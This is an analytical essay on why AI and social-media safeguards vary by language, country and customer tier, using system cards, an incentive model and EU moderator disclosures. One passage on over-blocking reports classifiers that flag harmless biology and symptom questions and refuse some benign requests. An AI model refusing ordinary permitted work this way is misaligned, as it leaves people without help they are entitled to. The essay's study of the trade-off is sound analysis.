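# Why AI safeguards may be strongest where developers face the most scrutiny

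## What AI safeguards are and how they can be uneven

An AI safeguard is anything a developer adds to prevent harm from its product, such as training that teaches a chatbot to decline dangerous requests, a filter that blocks the answer, an age limit, or a helpline number for a user in distress. The large developers sell much the same chatbots around the world, but the safeguards do not work equally well for everyone. In *Lost in Translation*, a set of tests the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) ran in March 2026, the chatbot Grok flatly rejected in English the claim that Donald Trump was acting as a "puppet for the Jews", but one of its Persian answers denied the claim only "in the strictest sense".

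A safety gap is the difference in how well a safeguard works for two groups facing the same risk. One possible explanation is that developers protect people best where outsiders would notice a failure and penalize the company for it. Other possible explanations are that developers have too little training text in some languages, earn too little in some markets to invest in safeguards there, or follow different laws in different places.

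### The layers of protection

A chatbot's safety depends on several layers of protection. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes protections at every stage from training a model to investigating the accounts that misuse it. Some of these apply wherever the model is used, but a company has to rebuild others for each language, country or kind of customer, and it can easily leave people out.

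The first safeguard is safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and to answer sensitive ones with care. Anthropic does part of it by rewarding the model for appropriate answers, which it defines partly from people's stated preferences and partly from its own idea of how Claude should behave. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so its effects are present in every copy of the model, in every country. But safety training rarely happens outside English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Where it does, it covers a handful of high-resource languages, meaning those with plenty of digital text and labelled data. The Forum gives no breakdown by company, but its members have little reason to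 understate their own efforts.

Another safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. Anthropic runs several at once, each watching for one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can either add instructions that steer the answer or stop the answer entirely. A developer can run the same classifier on traffic from anywhere, but it has to work in the language of the conversation. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer in Telugu, the fault may lie in the model, in the classifier that should have caught it, or in both. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear which of these explains the weaker safety outside English, and recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately.

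The third layer is the developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation begins. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an English text under a translated title, is many paragraphs long. It forbids romantic or sexual content involving minors and technical help with weapons, and it tells the model to put the wellbeing of a person in crisis ahead of the task. Extending such a text to another million users of the same app costs very little, but it covers only the developer's own apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to these instructions "do not apply to the Claude API", the interface through which other companies build the developer's model into their own products.

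Anthropic has measured how much this layer matters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results released with the model, reports the harmless response rate, which is the share of clearly harmful test requests that a model answers safely. The tests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% through the API with no instructions and 99.53% on claude.ai with the instructions, so the model failed about eleven times as often without them.

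The differences are wider in long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, reports that the model behaved appropriately throughout 69% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm on the bare API and 90% on claude.ai, each plus or minus nine percentage points. For child safety, the figures were 86% and 99%.

I would not lean on the exact numbers.

Anthropic wrote these tests, its own models did most of the grading, and it left out the real-time monitoring that it uses in production. It also revises the tests, and Claude Fable 5's score on claude.ai was 98.51% in the July card and 99.54% in the September one. Still, every model that the two cards tested on both claude.ai and the bare API scored higher on claude.ai. Few members of the public use the bare API directly, because companies that build on it normally write their own instructions, and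 the quality of those instructions depends on the company. Anthropic encourages these developers to add safeguards comparable to its system prompt if their users may include children or bad actors.

Product rules, such as age limits, form a fourth layer. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over and to confirm this when they open an account. A classifier flags anyone who later mentions being younger. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT and tries to estimate which accounts belong to them. When it is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the more protective version. A company can write one age rule for the whole world, but checking ages means dealing with local identity documents and privacy law.

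Developers also enforce their rules through human review and action against accounts. Anthropic looks for patterns of violations and can warn users or close their accounts. This works less directly when the account belongs to a business with thousands of users, and Anthropic suggests that API customers assign each user an ID so that they can trace individuals. Human review is the safeguard most plainly tied to language. At OpenAI, a small team of specially trained people examines conversations that automated systems have flagged for a serious risk of self-harm, before the company alerts a friend or relative whom the user has chosen. Such a team needs someone who can read the conversation, or a translation accurate enough to base that decision on.

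Crisis help has to be local. When a classifier on Claude.ai detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, a banner points the user to human support, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada, the Samaritans in the UK, or Life Link in Japan. Anthropic buys this directory from ThroughLine, a specialist supplier. ThroughLine's sales page, *For Trust & Safety Teams*, advertises more than 1,500 services in over 170 countries, with daily maintenance. These figures don't show whether a helpline answers at night or in the caller's language, but they give an idea of the work involved, since somebody has to keep track of closed helplines and changed numbers in each country.

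### Language, country and customer tier

Safeguards can vary along three dimensions. The first is language, as in the case of Grok's Persian answer. Gaps between languages are easy to miss because much testing leaves languages out or pools their results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Anthropic tests in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian) and pools them in the overall rates in its system cards. If each language had the same number of prompts, a pooled score of about 94.7% could mean that all seven did equally well, or that six scored 97% and the seventh 81%.

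Safeguards can also vary by country, even for users of the same model. In Italy, OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to verify ages by a live selfie, a government-issued ID or both. It requires such checks only in some locations, to comply with local law.

The third dimension is the customer tier, a class of customer with its own terms and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. The successor models are divided in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that have passed the company's verification programmes.

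Looser rules for a vetted security team are not necessarily a safety gap, because the team may pose less risk than an anonymous user. OpenAI offers its "trusted contact" feature, which alerts a friend or relative, to adults with personal accounts in most countries, but not in the shared workspaces it sells to businesses and universities. That difference is harder to justify, because a student in crisis has the same need on a university account as on a personal one.

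Users often live in a country where their language is the main one, but not always. A Persian speaker in Los Angeles is covered by American law and has access to American courts and a helpline, but still gets the model's Persian answers. An English speaker in Nairobi uses the model in the language it is best trained in, while relying on Kenyan institutions. Cases like these help separate the possible causes of a gap in safeguards. If Persian answers are also weaker for users in California, Iranian law cannot be the cause.

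### Too little protection and over-blocking

A safeguard can also fail by over-blocking, which means refusing or removing harmless content. Developers accept some over-blocking deliberately. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the classifiers conservatively, knowing that they would sometimes flag harmless requests and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic said the classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions on average. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Before the update, the switched requests had included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

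For any one classifier, the two errors trade off. The developer picks a threshold of suspicion, and a lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent requests. Standing instructions can have a similar effect. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless test requests on claude.ai, compared with none on the bare API. A classifier that works poorly in a language is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and changing the threshold doesn't fix that, so a neglected group can have harmless jokes blocked as well as threats missed.

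Social media offers a precedent. Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* finds that speakers of some languages are much less protected from harm than others. It cites an automated moderation system that classed a crude insult to a man as aggressive but failed to flag threats of rape against women. It also notes complaints of censorship from racialised and other minoritised groups. A test that counts only harmful answers would therefore miss any excessive restrictions that a poorly served group faces.

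### Scrutiny, market size and law

Scrutiny is the chance that outsiders, such as regulators, courts, journalists, researchers or advertisers, will notice a failure and be able to make the company face consequences for it. Both parts matter because a local researcher may document a failure that nobody with influence reads about, and a powerful regulator may never run a test.

Market size is different from scrutiny, though the two often go together. A company may protect users in a large market because it wants to keep their business, even if no journalist is watching. Scrutiny can also reach a language that brings developers little revenue. Many Persian speakers live in Iran, where sanctions leave American developers little to sell, but Persian still got an audit because an American organisation cared about antisemitism.

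Law is harder to separate from scrutiny, because regulators and courts also scrutinize companies. The difference is that law creates a duty, while scrutiny raises the chance of getting caught. Italy's age checks exist because the law requires them. A newspaper investigation can embarrass a company that has broken no law, and a statute that nobody enforces creates a duty with hardly any scrutiny. More law also doesn't always bring more protection sooner. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, and *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that the EU would follow some weeks later "to account for regional requirements". For those weeks, one of the world's most heavily regulated markets lacked a protection available elsewhere, and neglect is a poor explanation for the delay.

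Training data may also explain the unevenness. ADL attributes much of the weakness in Persian to training text, because far more English material names and rejects antisemitic ideas. English has the most text, much of the revenue and most of the scrutiny, so any of these could explain a gap between English and a smaller language. Cases where the explanations predict different results are more informative, such as a language with plenty of text but little outside scrutiny.

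### Why social media is relevant evidence

Much of the evidence on uneven protection concerns social media moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts. It is relevant to AI because the two industries are similar. In both, a few companies run global products and face costs that rise with each language. Some companies, including Google and Meta, work in both industries. Leung shows how much protection depends on seemingly mundane decisions, such as which languages a platform's moderators speak and which ones it translates its rules into.

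Leung's starkest case is Myanmar. In 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users there and four moderators who spoke Burmese, based in Manila and Dublin. That was roughly one moderator for every 1.8 million users. Facebook's automated tools were no better. Its translation system, for example, turned a Burmese call to kill members of a minority into an English sentence about a rainbow. Leung quotes a judgement that the language problem was "eminently solvable" but "not a priority". United Nations investigators later found that Facebook had been slow and ineffective against the hate speech that fed the mass violence against the Rohingya around 2017.

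The main limit of this comparison is that a single AI model serves every language, while a moderator works only in the languages they speak. Hiring a Burmese speaker does not improve moderation in Amharic, but safety training in English can partly carry over to languages the developer never worked on, so those languages may still have some protection. The platforms' record is therefore a better guide to human review and crisis help, which need people and local knowledge, than to safety training.

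Chatbot failures are also less visible than failures of platform moderation. Anyone who sees a hateful post can report it or send it to a journalist, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader. Outsiders learn of a failure when that person comes forward, when a court case makes the logs public, or when somebody tests the chatbot in the right language. AI companies may therefore face less scrutiny in small languages than platforms do.

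## Why a company might protect some users better than others

A company can leave some users poorly protected without meaning them any harm. If it chooses safeguards based on what it would lose without them, it will protect users best where failures would hurt the company most.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a safeguard would prevent N harmful incidents a year. Each incident has a probability p of becoming costly to the company, because a journalist reports it, a regulator investigates or the victim sues. When that happens, the company loses an amount C in fines, damages and lost business. If the safeguard costs K a year, a company that looks only at its own finances adds it when

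N × p × C > K

Scrutiny mainly affects p, but it also affects C to a lesser extent, because a powerful regulator can impose larger losses than a weak one. The figures below are invented and assume that every incident does $10,000 of harm to the people affected, regardless of language.

| Invented case | Incidents prevented (N) | Chance of becoming costly (p) | Cost to the company (C) | Expected saving (N × p × C) | Price (K) | Harm prevented |
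| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Smaller language | 1,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 | $0.5 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Smaller language, more scrutiny | 1,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $5 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Smaller language, more scrutiny, English training already prevents 800 | 200 | 1% | $500,000 | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |

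In English, the company spends $5 million on the safeguard to save $20 million, so it builds it. In the smaller language, it would spend $2 million to save $500,000, so it doesn't, and speakers suffer $10 million of harm. The safeguard would cost less there and prevent just as much harm, but the company bears too little of that harm to justify the expense. Scrutiny above 0.4% would change the decision, even if it stayed below the English level, and at 1% the safeguard would clearly save the company more than it costs.

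In the last row, safety training in English has carried over and already prevents 800 of the incidents. This helps the speakers but weakens the case for giving them their own safeguard. Because only 200 incidents are left to prevent, the chance of a costly failure would have to exceed 2% before the company acted. In this example, the remaining harm is $2 million, exactly the price of preventing it, so society loses nothing if the company doesn't add the safeguard. If each incident did $20,000 of harm, the remaining harm would be twice that price, and society would lose. A remaining gap therefore doesn't prove neglect unless we also know how much harm remains and what it would cost to remove.

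The economics of accident law has a standard treatment of the problem in the second row. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm done only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, because that chance weakens deterrence. In the smaller language, the company expects to lose $500 per incident (0.1% of $500,000), a twentieth of the harm. For its expected loss to equal the full $10,000 of harm, each exposed incident would have to cost it $10 million. In English, it expects to lose $20,000 per incident, twice the harm, which gives it a reason to be too cautious and block harmless requests.

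Lawsuits are a weak remedy when victims rarely sue. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations in choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, administrative costs, and the chance that injurers never face a suit. A chatbot user in a small language may not realize that an English speaker would have received a safer answer, and may have to sue a foreign company for compensation. That favours rules a regulator can enforce before anyone is hurt. But the developer usually knows far more about its model than the regulator does, which favours liability.

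The model is crude in several ways. Incidents are not equally newsworthy, and one death with a chat log attached may damage a company more than a thousand bad answers that nobody publishes. Some employees also want to prevent harm for its own sake, but they have to know about it first. A company with nobody reading complaints in Amharic may badly underestimate N. Outside scrutiny can therefore change a company's behaviour by revealing harm it didn't know about, even if no penalty follows.

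### Rival explanations

The same uneven result can come from other terms in the formula.

Scarce data can make a safeguard more expensive or less effective. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) report in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* that ten languages make up 82% of internet content. A classifier trained on few examples will miss more, so a company under equal pressure everywhere would still do worse in languages with little data. But a company can buy some of the data it lacks. Mukherjee and Mathew suggest short annotation sessions with local speakers, artificially generated text checked against local culture, and smaller regional models such as AfriBERTa and IndicBERT. If these methods work as cheaply as Mukherjee and Mathew expect, some of today's scarcity reflects earlier decisions not to spend.

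Revenue per user matters even when p is zero, because a company loses more money when a subscriber in Germany feels unsafe and leaves than when a free user leaves in a country where advertising is cheap. Revenue is also hard to separate from scrutiny, because it gives governments leverage. A regulator that can threaten a tenth of a company's sales is more likely to get a meeting at headquarters than one that can only block an unprofitable service.

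Some costs also stay about the same however many people speak a language, such as translating the rules, writing test questions and finding reviewers. These costs are trivial when spread over 100 million speakers, but with half a million speakers they may exceed everything the company earns from them. The Media Leader, a trade publication, notes that some platforms have settled on one moderator per language, about what one would expect from a company paying the minimum fixed cost.

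These costs may now be falling quickly. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) says its newer AI systems can enforce its rules in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any language "based on need". If cost was the main obstacle, protection should now spread even to languages that no journalist is watching. However, a system can cover a language without enforcing the rules accurately in it. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta promises to switch to the new systems only when they have consistently beaten the existing ones in all its tests, which is a low bar in a language it has barely moderated.

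A country's laws can make a failure there more serious for the company, or require a safeguard. Finally, the risks may differ. A smaller safeguard is sensible for a language that has few users, or whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous. The Media Leader reports that the reasons researchers suggested for uneven moderator staffing include content volume and the amount of harmful content. Volume can't fully explain the unevenness, since *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found large disparities even relative to the amount of content in each language. And a small language community in the middle of a civil war may need more protection per user than a large one at peace.

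### The argument over allocating by volume

Most platforms spend the most on safety where they have the most users, according to Mukherjee and Mathew, who work on trust and safety at Upwork and on policy at Bumble. Budgets are limited, and there is a reasonable case for spending them this way. If incidents are equally common and equally harmful among speakers of two languages, and a safeguard costs the same in both, then protecting 50 million users of one language prevents 50 times as much harm as protecting a million users of the other. Counting users also means the company doesn't have to judge which communities most deserve help, a judgement that many governments would like to influence.

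Mukherjee and Mathew object that this abandons small communities at high risk and entrenches existing exclusion, because the languages with the best tools keep getting better ones. They propose ranking communities by risk instead, with

R = f(vulnerability, service impact)

Vulnerability covers conflict, social instability and large numbers of young users. Service impact covers how much people rely on the platform and how badly its AI currently serves them. Under this rule, Facebook would have examined Myanmar closely in 2015, even though it had few users there by its standards.

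The formula is a list of things to consider, since it doesn't define f or include any weights. It also leaves out the number of people. If a company applied it literally, a village in danger could outrank a province in slightly less danger, so the company would have to add population.

But the volume rule is flawed even for a company with no special concern for minorities, because it is based on the total number of users rather than on how much harm the next dollar would prevent. After years of work on English, another million dollars might prevent 50 incidents there, while the first million spent on a neglected language might prevent 500. (These numbers are invented too.) A company that wanted to prevent as much harm as possible would then move to the smaller language well before it had finished with English.

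Mukherjee and Mathew also argue that language equity is good business, since users who feel safe stay longer and post more. This may be true in growing markets, but if it were true everywhere, companies would have discovered it by now, unless they aren't measuring what they lose. Mukherjee and Mathew concede that it is hard to tell whether users leave because they feel unsafe, and that finding out requires exit surveys or an analysis of support tickets.

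### When strict rules spread and when companies split the product

Pressure in one place can protect people elsewhere if the company sells everyone the same product. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) named this process and described how the European Union exports its standards without needing other countries' consent. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford lists five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market that companies can't afford to leave, regulators with enough capacity, and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must apply to something that, unlike capital, can't move away, such as consumers. Companies must also prefer one standard to several.

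That last condition explains most of the variation. Sometimes the law makes a split impossible. A global merger, for example, can't go ahead in one country but not in another. In other cases, a split is technically impossible, or separate versions are too expensive. A company may also want to protect its reputation by not showing customers elsewhere that it takes less care of them than it does of Europeans.

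Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to AI while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They expected companies to keep a single version where a separate EU version would require "early forking", which means changing something fundamental at the start of development and then maintaining two systems in parallel. They thought companies were much less likely to keep a single version under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how large platforms moderate content, and its companion law on competition, because splitting would be cheap and the banned behaviour profitable. They seem to have been at least partly right. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms responded to rules such as the DSA by redesigning only their European services.

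Some of a chatbot's protections are harder to vary by location than others. Safety training is in the model's weights, and few developers would want to train and maintain a less safe model just for users outside Europe. If a European regulator forces a change to that training, people in Nairobi probably benefit too, at least when they use the same language. System prompts, age checks and reporting tools are easy to vary by location. Geoblocking, which switches a feature off only for users in certain places, is even easier, and X used it in 2026 for some of Grok's image editing.

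Web privacy shows how often companies take each course. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries and recorded cookie banners and connections to trackers. Of the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries, 119 showed a banner in every country and 97 in none. Another 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, the two EU members in the study. On average, sites made about half as many tracker connections when visited from the EU. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", protecting Europeans but doing little for anyone else.

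Brazil is the most useful country in the study for separating the effects of law and scrutiny. Its privacy law closely follows the European one, but its regulator has so far concentrated on matters such as data breaches. About 73% of the common sites showed a banner in Germany and Spain, compared with no more than 46% in Brazil, so compliance was lower where a similar law was enforced less. But Brazil is also a less lucrative market than the EU, which could explain some of the difference. Websites also earn money from tracking, which gives them more reason to treat users differently by country than they would have with a safeguard that costs little to extend.

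For AI, the evidence that rules spread across borders comes mostly from documents. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) covers a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of the firms that cited the Act had headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". A non-European firm may cite the Act only because it sells in Europe, so the figure doesn't show that customers elsewhere benefit. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI developers around the world use the vocabulary of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but that only the French company Mistral explicitly referred to the AI Act. The paper came out before August 2026, when the EU could first enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

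A company can also respond to strict rules by keeping its product out of a market, which leaves users there with no product rather than a safer one. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. GovAI counted 68 such cases across both markets and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection rules. The UK and EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU's rate is higher probably because it enforces the rules more aggressively and clarifies them more slowly. Such cases have become less common, and GovAI found none among public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026.

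### Predictions that separate scrutiny from its rivals

Scrutiny and its rivals lead to different predictions in several cases:

- If scrutiny drives protection, safeguards should improve soon after a scandal, lawsuit or investigation, and mainly in the place or language concerned. The available text, the revenue and the number of speakers hardly change in a few weeks. A new law might, so the clearest cases are those where the law stayed the same.
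- Small languages with strong institutions behind them should do better than their size suggests. Estonian has about a million speakers and the backing of EU law, while Bengali has more than 200 million speakers and far less regulatory attention. Allocation by volume would favour Bengali.
- Speakers of one language should get different protection in different countries, for example French speakers in France and in Ivory Coast. Scarce data can't explain such a gap. Revenue and law could, so it would count for scrutiny only where those are similar.
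- Where two countries have similar laws, the one that enforces them should get more protection.
- Within a language, companies should guard best against the harms that outsiders test for. Fixed costs and revenue per user give no reason for antisemitism to get more attention than hatred of a local minority, although the available training text might.
- Languages that appear in well-known public tests should improve faster than similar languages that don't. This could also mean that companies are fixing the test and little else.
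- Public chatbots that carry the developer's name should have stronger safeguards than the same model inside another company's product, where an outsider may not know whom to blame. Differences in the customers' needs and risks would have to be ruled out first.

Some findings would count against scrutiny as the explanation. If protection closely follows the amount of text available in a language, regardless of outside scrutiny, then data is the better explanation. If cheaper and more capable models close the gaps in languages that nobody outside the companies has tested, the main obstacle was probably cost or technology.

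## Moderator numbers by language in European disclosures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish how many moderators they have for each official language, which makes it possible to check some of these predictions against staffing figures. The requirement covers social networks, online shops and search engines. As of August 2026, the list of reporting services in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* included no standalone chatbot, so the figures apply to AI safeguards only by analogy.

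### What platforms have to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires most online services to report on their moderation once a year. The largest must report every six months and describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills. They must also publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language, as Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) explain in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The Act sets no minimum number of moderators for any language, so a platform with only one Italian-speaking moderator meets the reporting duty by disclosing that figure.

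Moderator counts are hard to interpret because platforms don't have to say how much content they carry in each language. Fifty moderators might be plenty for Estonian but far too few for Spanish. Platforms also file a reason for each moderation decision in a public database, but they don't have to state the content's language there. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of these decisions by eight platforms. None of the eight had given the language, according to an article on the work published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

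### Dividing moderators by content

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) therefore uses its own estimates of the amount of content. It takes moderator counts for YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn from reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, and averages each platform's counts over its reports. It assumes that a platform had no moderators for any EU language missing from its reports.

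The content estimates cover only X and YouTube. The X estimates use TwitterDay, a collection of 375 million tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. The YouTube estimates use a random sample of about 26,000 videos. A language that accounts for one video in a thousand would appear only about 26 times in that sample, so the YouTube estimates for small languages are rough.

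The researchers used fastText, a program that predicts the language of a text and gives each prediction a confidence score. These scores can be misleading for short posts full of slang and names, so native speakers checked a sample of the predictions. The researchers then used isotonic regression to convert each score into the share of predictions that were correct at about that score. The method's only constraint is that a higher score can't correspond to a lower share. Suppose fastText labels 1,000 posts as Bulgarian with 90% confidence, but native speakers confirm only 60% of those they check. The calibrated estimate would be about 600 Bulgarian posts. The researchers also resampled their data 1,000 times to estimate how much chance could affect the results, but this doesn't correct for errors in the platforms' own moderator counts.

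They could then compare each language with English:

relative allocation = (M ÷ V) ÷ (M_English ÷ V_English)

M is the number of moderators for a language and V is the number of posts in it. A result of 100% means that the language has as many moderators per post as English. Italian on X shows how the calculation works:

1. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* gives the study's estimate of 92,000 Bulgarian posts a day. Italian posts are 78 times as common, which makes about 7.2 million a day.
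2. X reported one moderator with Italian as a primary language for April to September 2024. That is 0.14 moderators per million daily posts.
3. English had 27 moderators per million daily posts, so Italian got about 0.5% of the English allocation.

X would have needed about 190 Italian speakers to match English. This example combines a single report with the study's content estimates, so the study's own figure for Italian may differ because it averages several reports.

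Ratios based on one or two moderators change sharply when even one is added or removed. One moderator for 92,000 Bulgarian posts is 11 per million, well below the English ratio, yet Tonneau and colleagues rank Bulgarian above English. Averaging over several reports might explain the discrepancy, since three Bulgarian-speaking moderators instead of one would be enough to raise the ratio above that for English.

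The results for larger languages are more reliable. On X, Portuguese received 9% of English's allocation, and Arabic and Spanish received 7% each. Only German and Bulgarian had a higher allocation than English. YouTube gave most EU languages more moderators per video than English, with Spanish and Portuguese the notable exceptions. Languages spoken mainly in the Global South averaged 55% of YouTube's English allocation.

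About 16 million EU users of X (14%) had no moderator for their national language, compared with 8 million on LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million on Snapchat (7%). YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly every official EU language. In countries where X had no moderators for the national language, that language accounted for 31% of tweets on average, so moderators could presumably read some of the rest.

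X's report for April to September 2024 shows worse coverage than the average, listing no moderators with Dutch, Swedish, Romanian or Czech as a primary or secondary language. Twelve EU countries had no listed moderator for their main language, not counting Belgium, where many people speak French. By X's own figures, those twelve countries had about 22 million monthly users, including 8.4 million in the Netherlands.

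### Problems with English as the baseline

English-language moderators don't work only on English posts from Europe. X said in its first report that its teams "are not specifically designated to only work on EU matters", as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) noted. Some of these moderators probably also handle images and translated posts. If so, dividing the total number of English-language moderators by the number of English posts exaggerates how well X protects English speakers.

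This is unlikely to explain the gap on X. Spanish would have been level with English only if X's English moderators had spent just 7% of their time on English posts.

YouTube's gap is less certain because it would disappear if only 55% of the people counted under English were reviewing English content. Until August 2024, YouTube's English count included "agnostic" reviewers, who mostly check material that can be judged without knowing a particular language, such as nudity. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 6,908 of them separately for the first half of 2025, compared with 3,198 people under English. The English figure also includes engineers and product managers.

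YouTube's English count was therefore probably far too high for this purpose during most of the period that Tonneau and colleagues studied. Outsiders couldn't have corrected it because YouTube published no separate figure for agnostic reviewers. A lower English count would strengthen the finding that most EU languages get more than English, but it might also eliminate the apparent shortfall in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

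The counts for other languages have problems too. One person can appear under several languages. The 2025 YouTube figures add up to about 12,500, while the full-time equivalent of the whole workforce, including contractors and temporary staff, was just over 8,600. Google also says that reviewers may use translation tools, so a platform can review posts in a language that none of its moderators speak.

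Translation is a poor substitute for knowing the language, however. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports a study in which people read Mandarin posts, either in the original or in English translation, and said whether they broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers.

### Whether more moderators mean better enforcement

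Moderator counts measure a platform's effort, but users care about whether it removes threats and leaves jokes alone. X's report for April to September 2024 allows a rough comparison between staffing and enforcement. The rates below are the report's six-month totals divided by X's monthly users in each country.

| Country | Moderators with the main language as primary | Monthly users (millions) | Notices of illegal or harmful speech per 1,000 users | Median hours to handle such a notice | Violent posts removed after a user report and human review, per 1,000 users |
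| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 69 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| France | 67 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Spain | 15 | 16.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Italy | 1 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Poland | 0 | 9.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The number of moderators per language ranges from 0 to 69, but the removal rate hardly varies. X also handled notices from Italy, Poland and the Netherlands faster than those from France. In Italy it removed about 10,000 posts for violent speech after human review, or nearly 80 per working day, which is a lot for one Italian speaker to review. English speakers with translation tools probably made many of these decisions, and some of the posts may have been in English.

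That makes moderator numbers a weaker guide to how well users are protected. But removal rates and handling times don't show whether the decisions were right. A reviewer who relies on a bad translation can quickly remove a harmless Dutch joke or leave up a threat.

X's moderator numbers by language follow the number of notices more closely than the number of users. German users sent about 12 times as many notices per head as Dutch users. This fits the scrutiny explanation, because the company learns from a notice that an outsider has noticed something and may pursue it. The German figure could also reflect broader speech laws or more illegal speech. Notices don't fully explain staffing, since Spain sent three quarters as many as France, but Spanish had less than a quarter as many primary-language moderators as French.

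X says it looked at which languages were most common in the reports its moderators reviewed and hired accordingly. Allocating moderators by volume this way can perpetuate neglect. Dutch users who get poor responses may stop reporting, which would give X less reason to hire a Dutch speaker.

### The standardised reports of 2025 and 2026

The Commission introduced a standard template in July 2025, and in February 2026 platforms published the first reports that used it. A second round followed in August. Trujillo and colleagues audited eight social media platforms' first-round reports, which cover the second half of 2025, and found problems at every platform.

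The moderator counts remain hard to compare. X reported more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Meta listed all of its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. Repeating the calculation by Tonneau and colleagues with Meta's new figures would therefore compare every language with Meta's entire workforce. Meta also uses some Spanish and Portuguese speakers for content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 agnostic reviewers without explaining what they do.

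The accuracy figures could be more useful than the staffing figures because they measure results. Only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official EU languages. X reported it for seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke it down by country instead. Pinterest did not break it down by language or country.

Even complete figures need careful reading. Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 100% but a recall of 52%, where recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that a system catches. Both can be true because most posts are harmless, so a system can classify almost every post correctly and still miss about half of the violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. If platforms measured recall the same way for every language, the results would directly show the safety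 gap in automated moderation.

### X and YouTube under the same law

YouTube had 23 Bulgarian reviewers in early 2025, while X had listed one a few months before. TikTok had 38, according to INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate. YouTube's EU audience is about seven times as large as X's, but that accounts for only part of the difference between YouTube and X. Neither the law nor scarce data can explain the rest, because both platforms have the same duties under the DSA and the amount of digital text in Bulgarian is the same for both.

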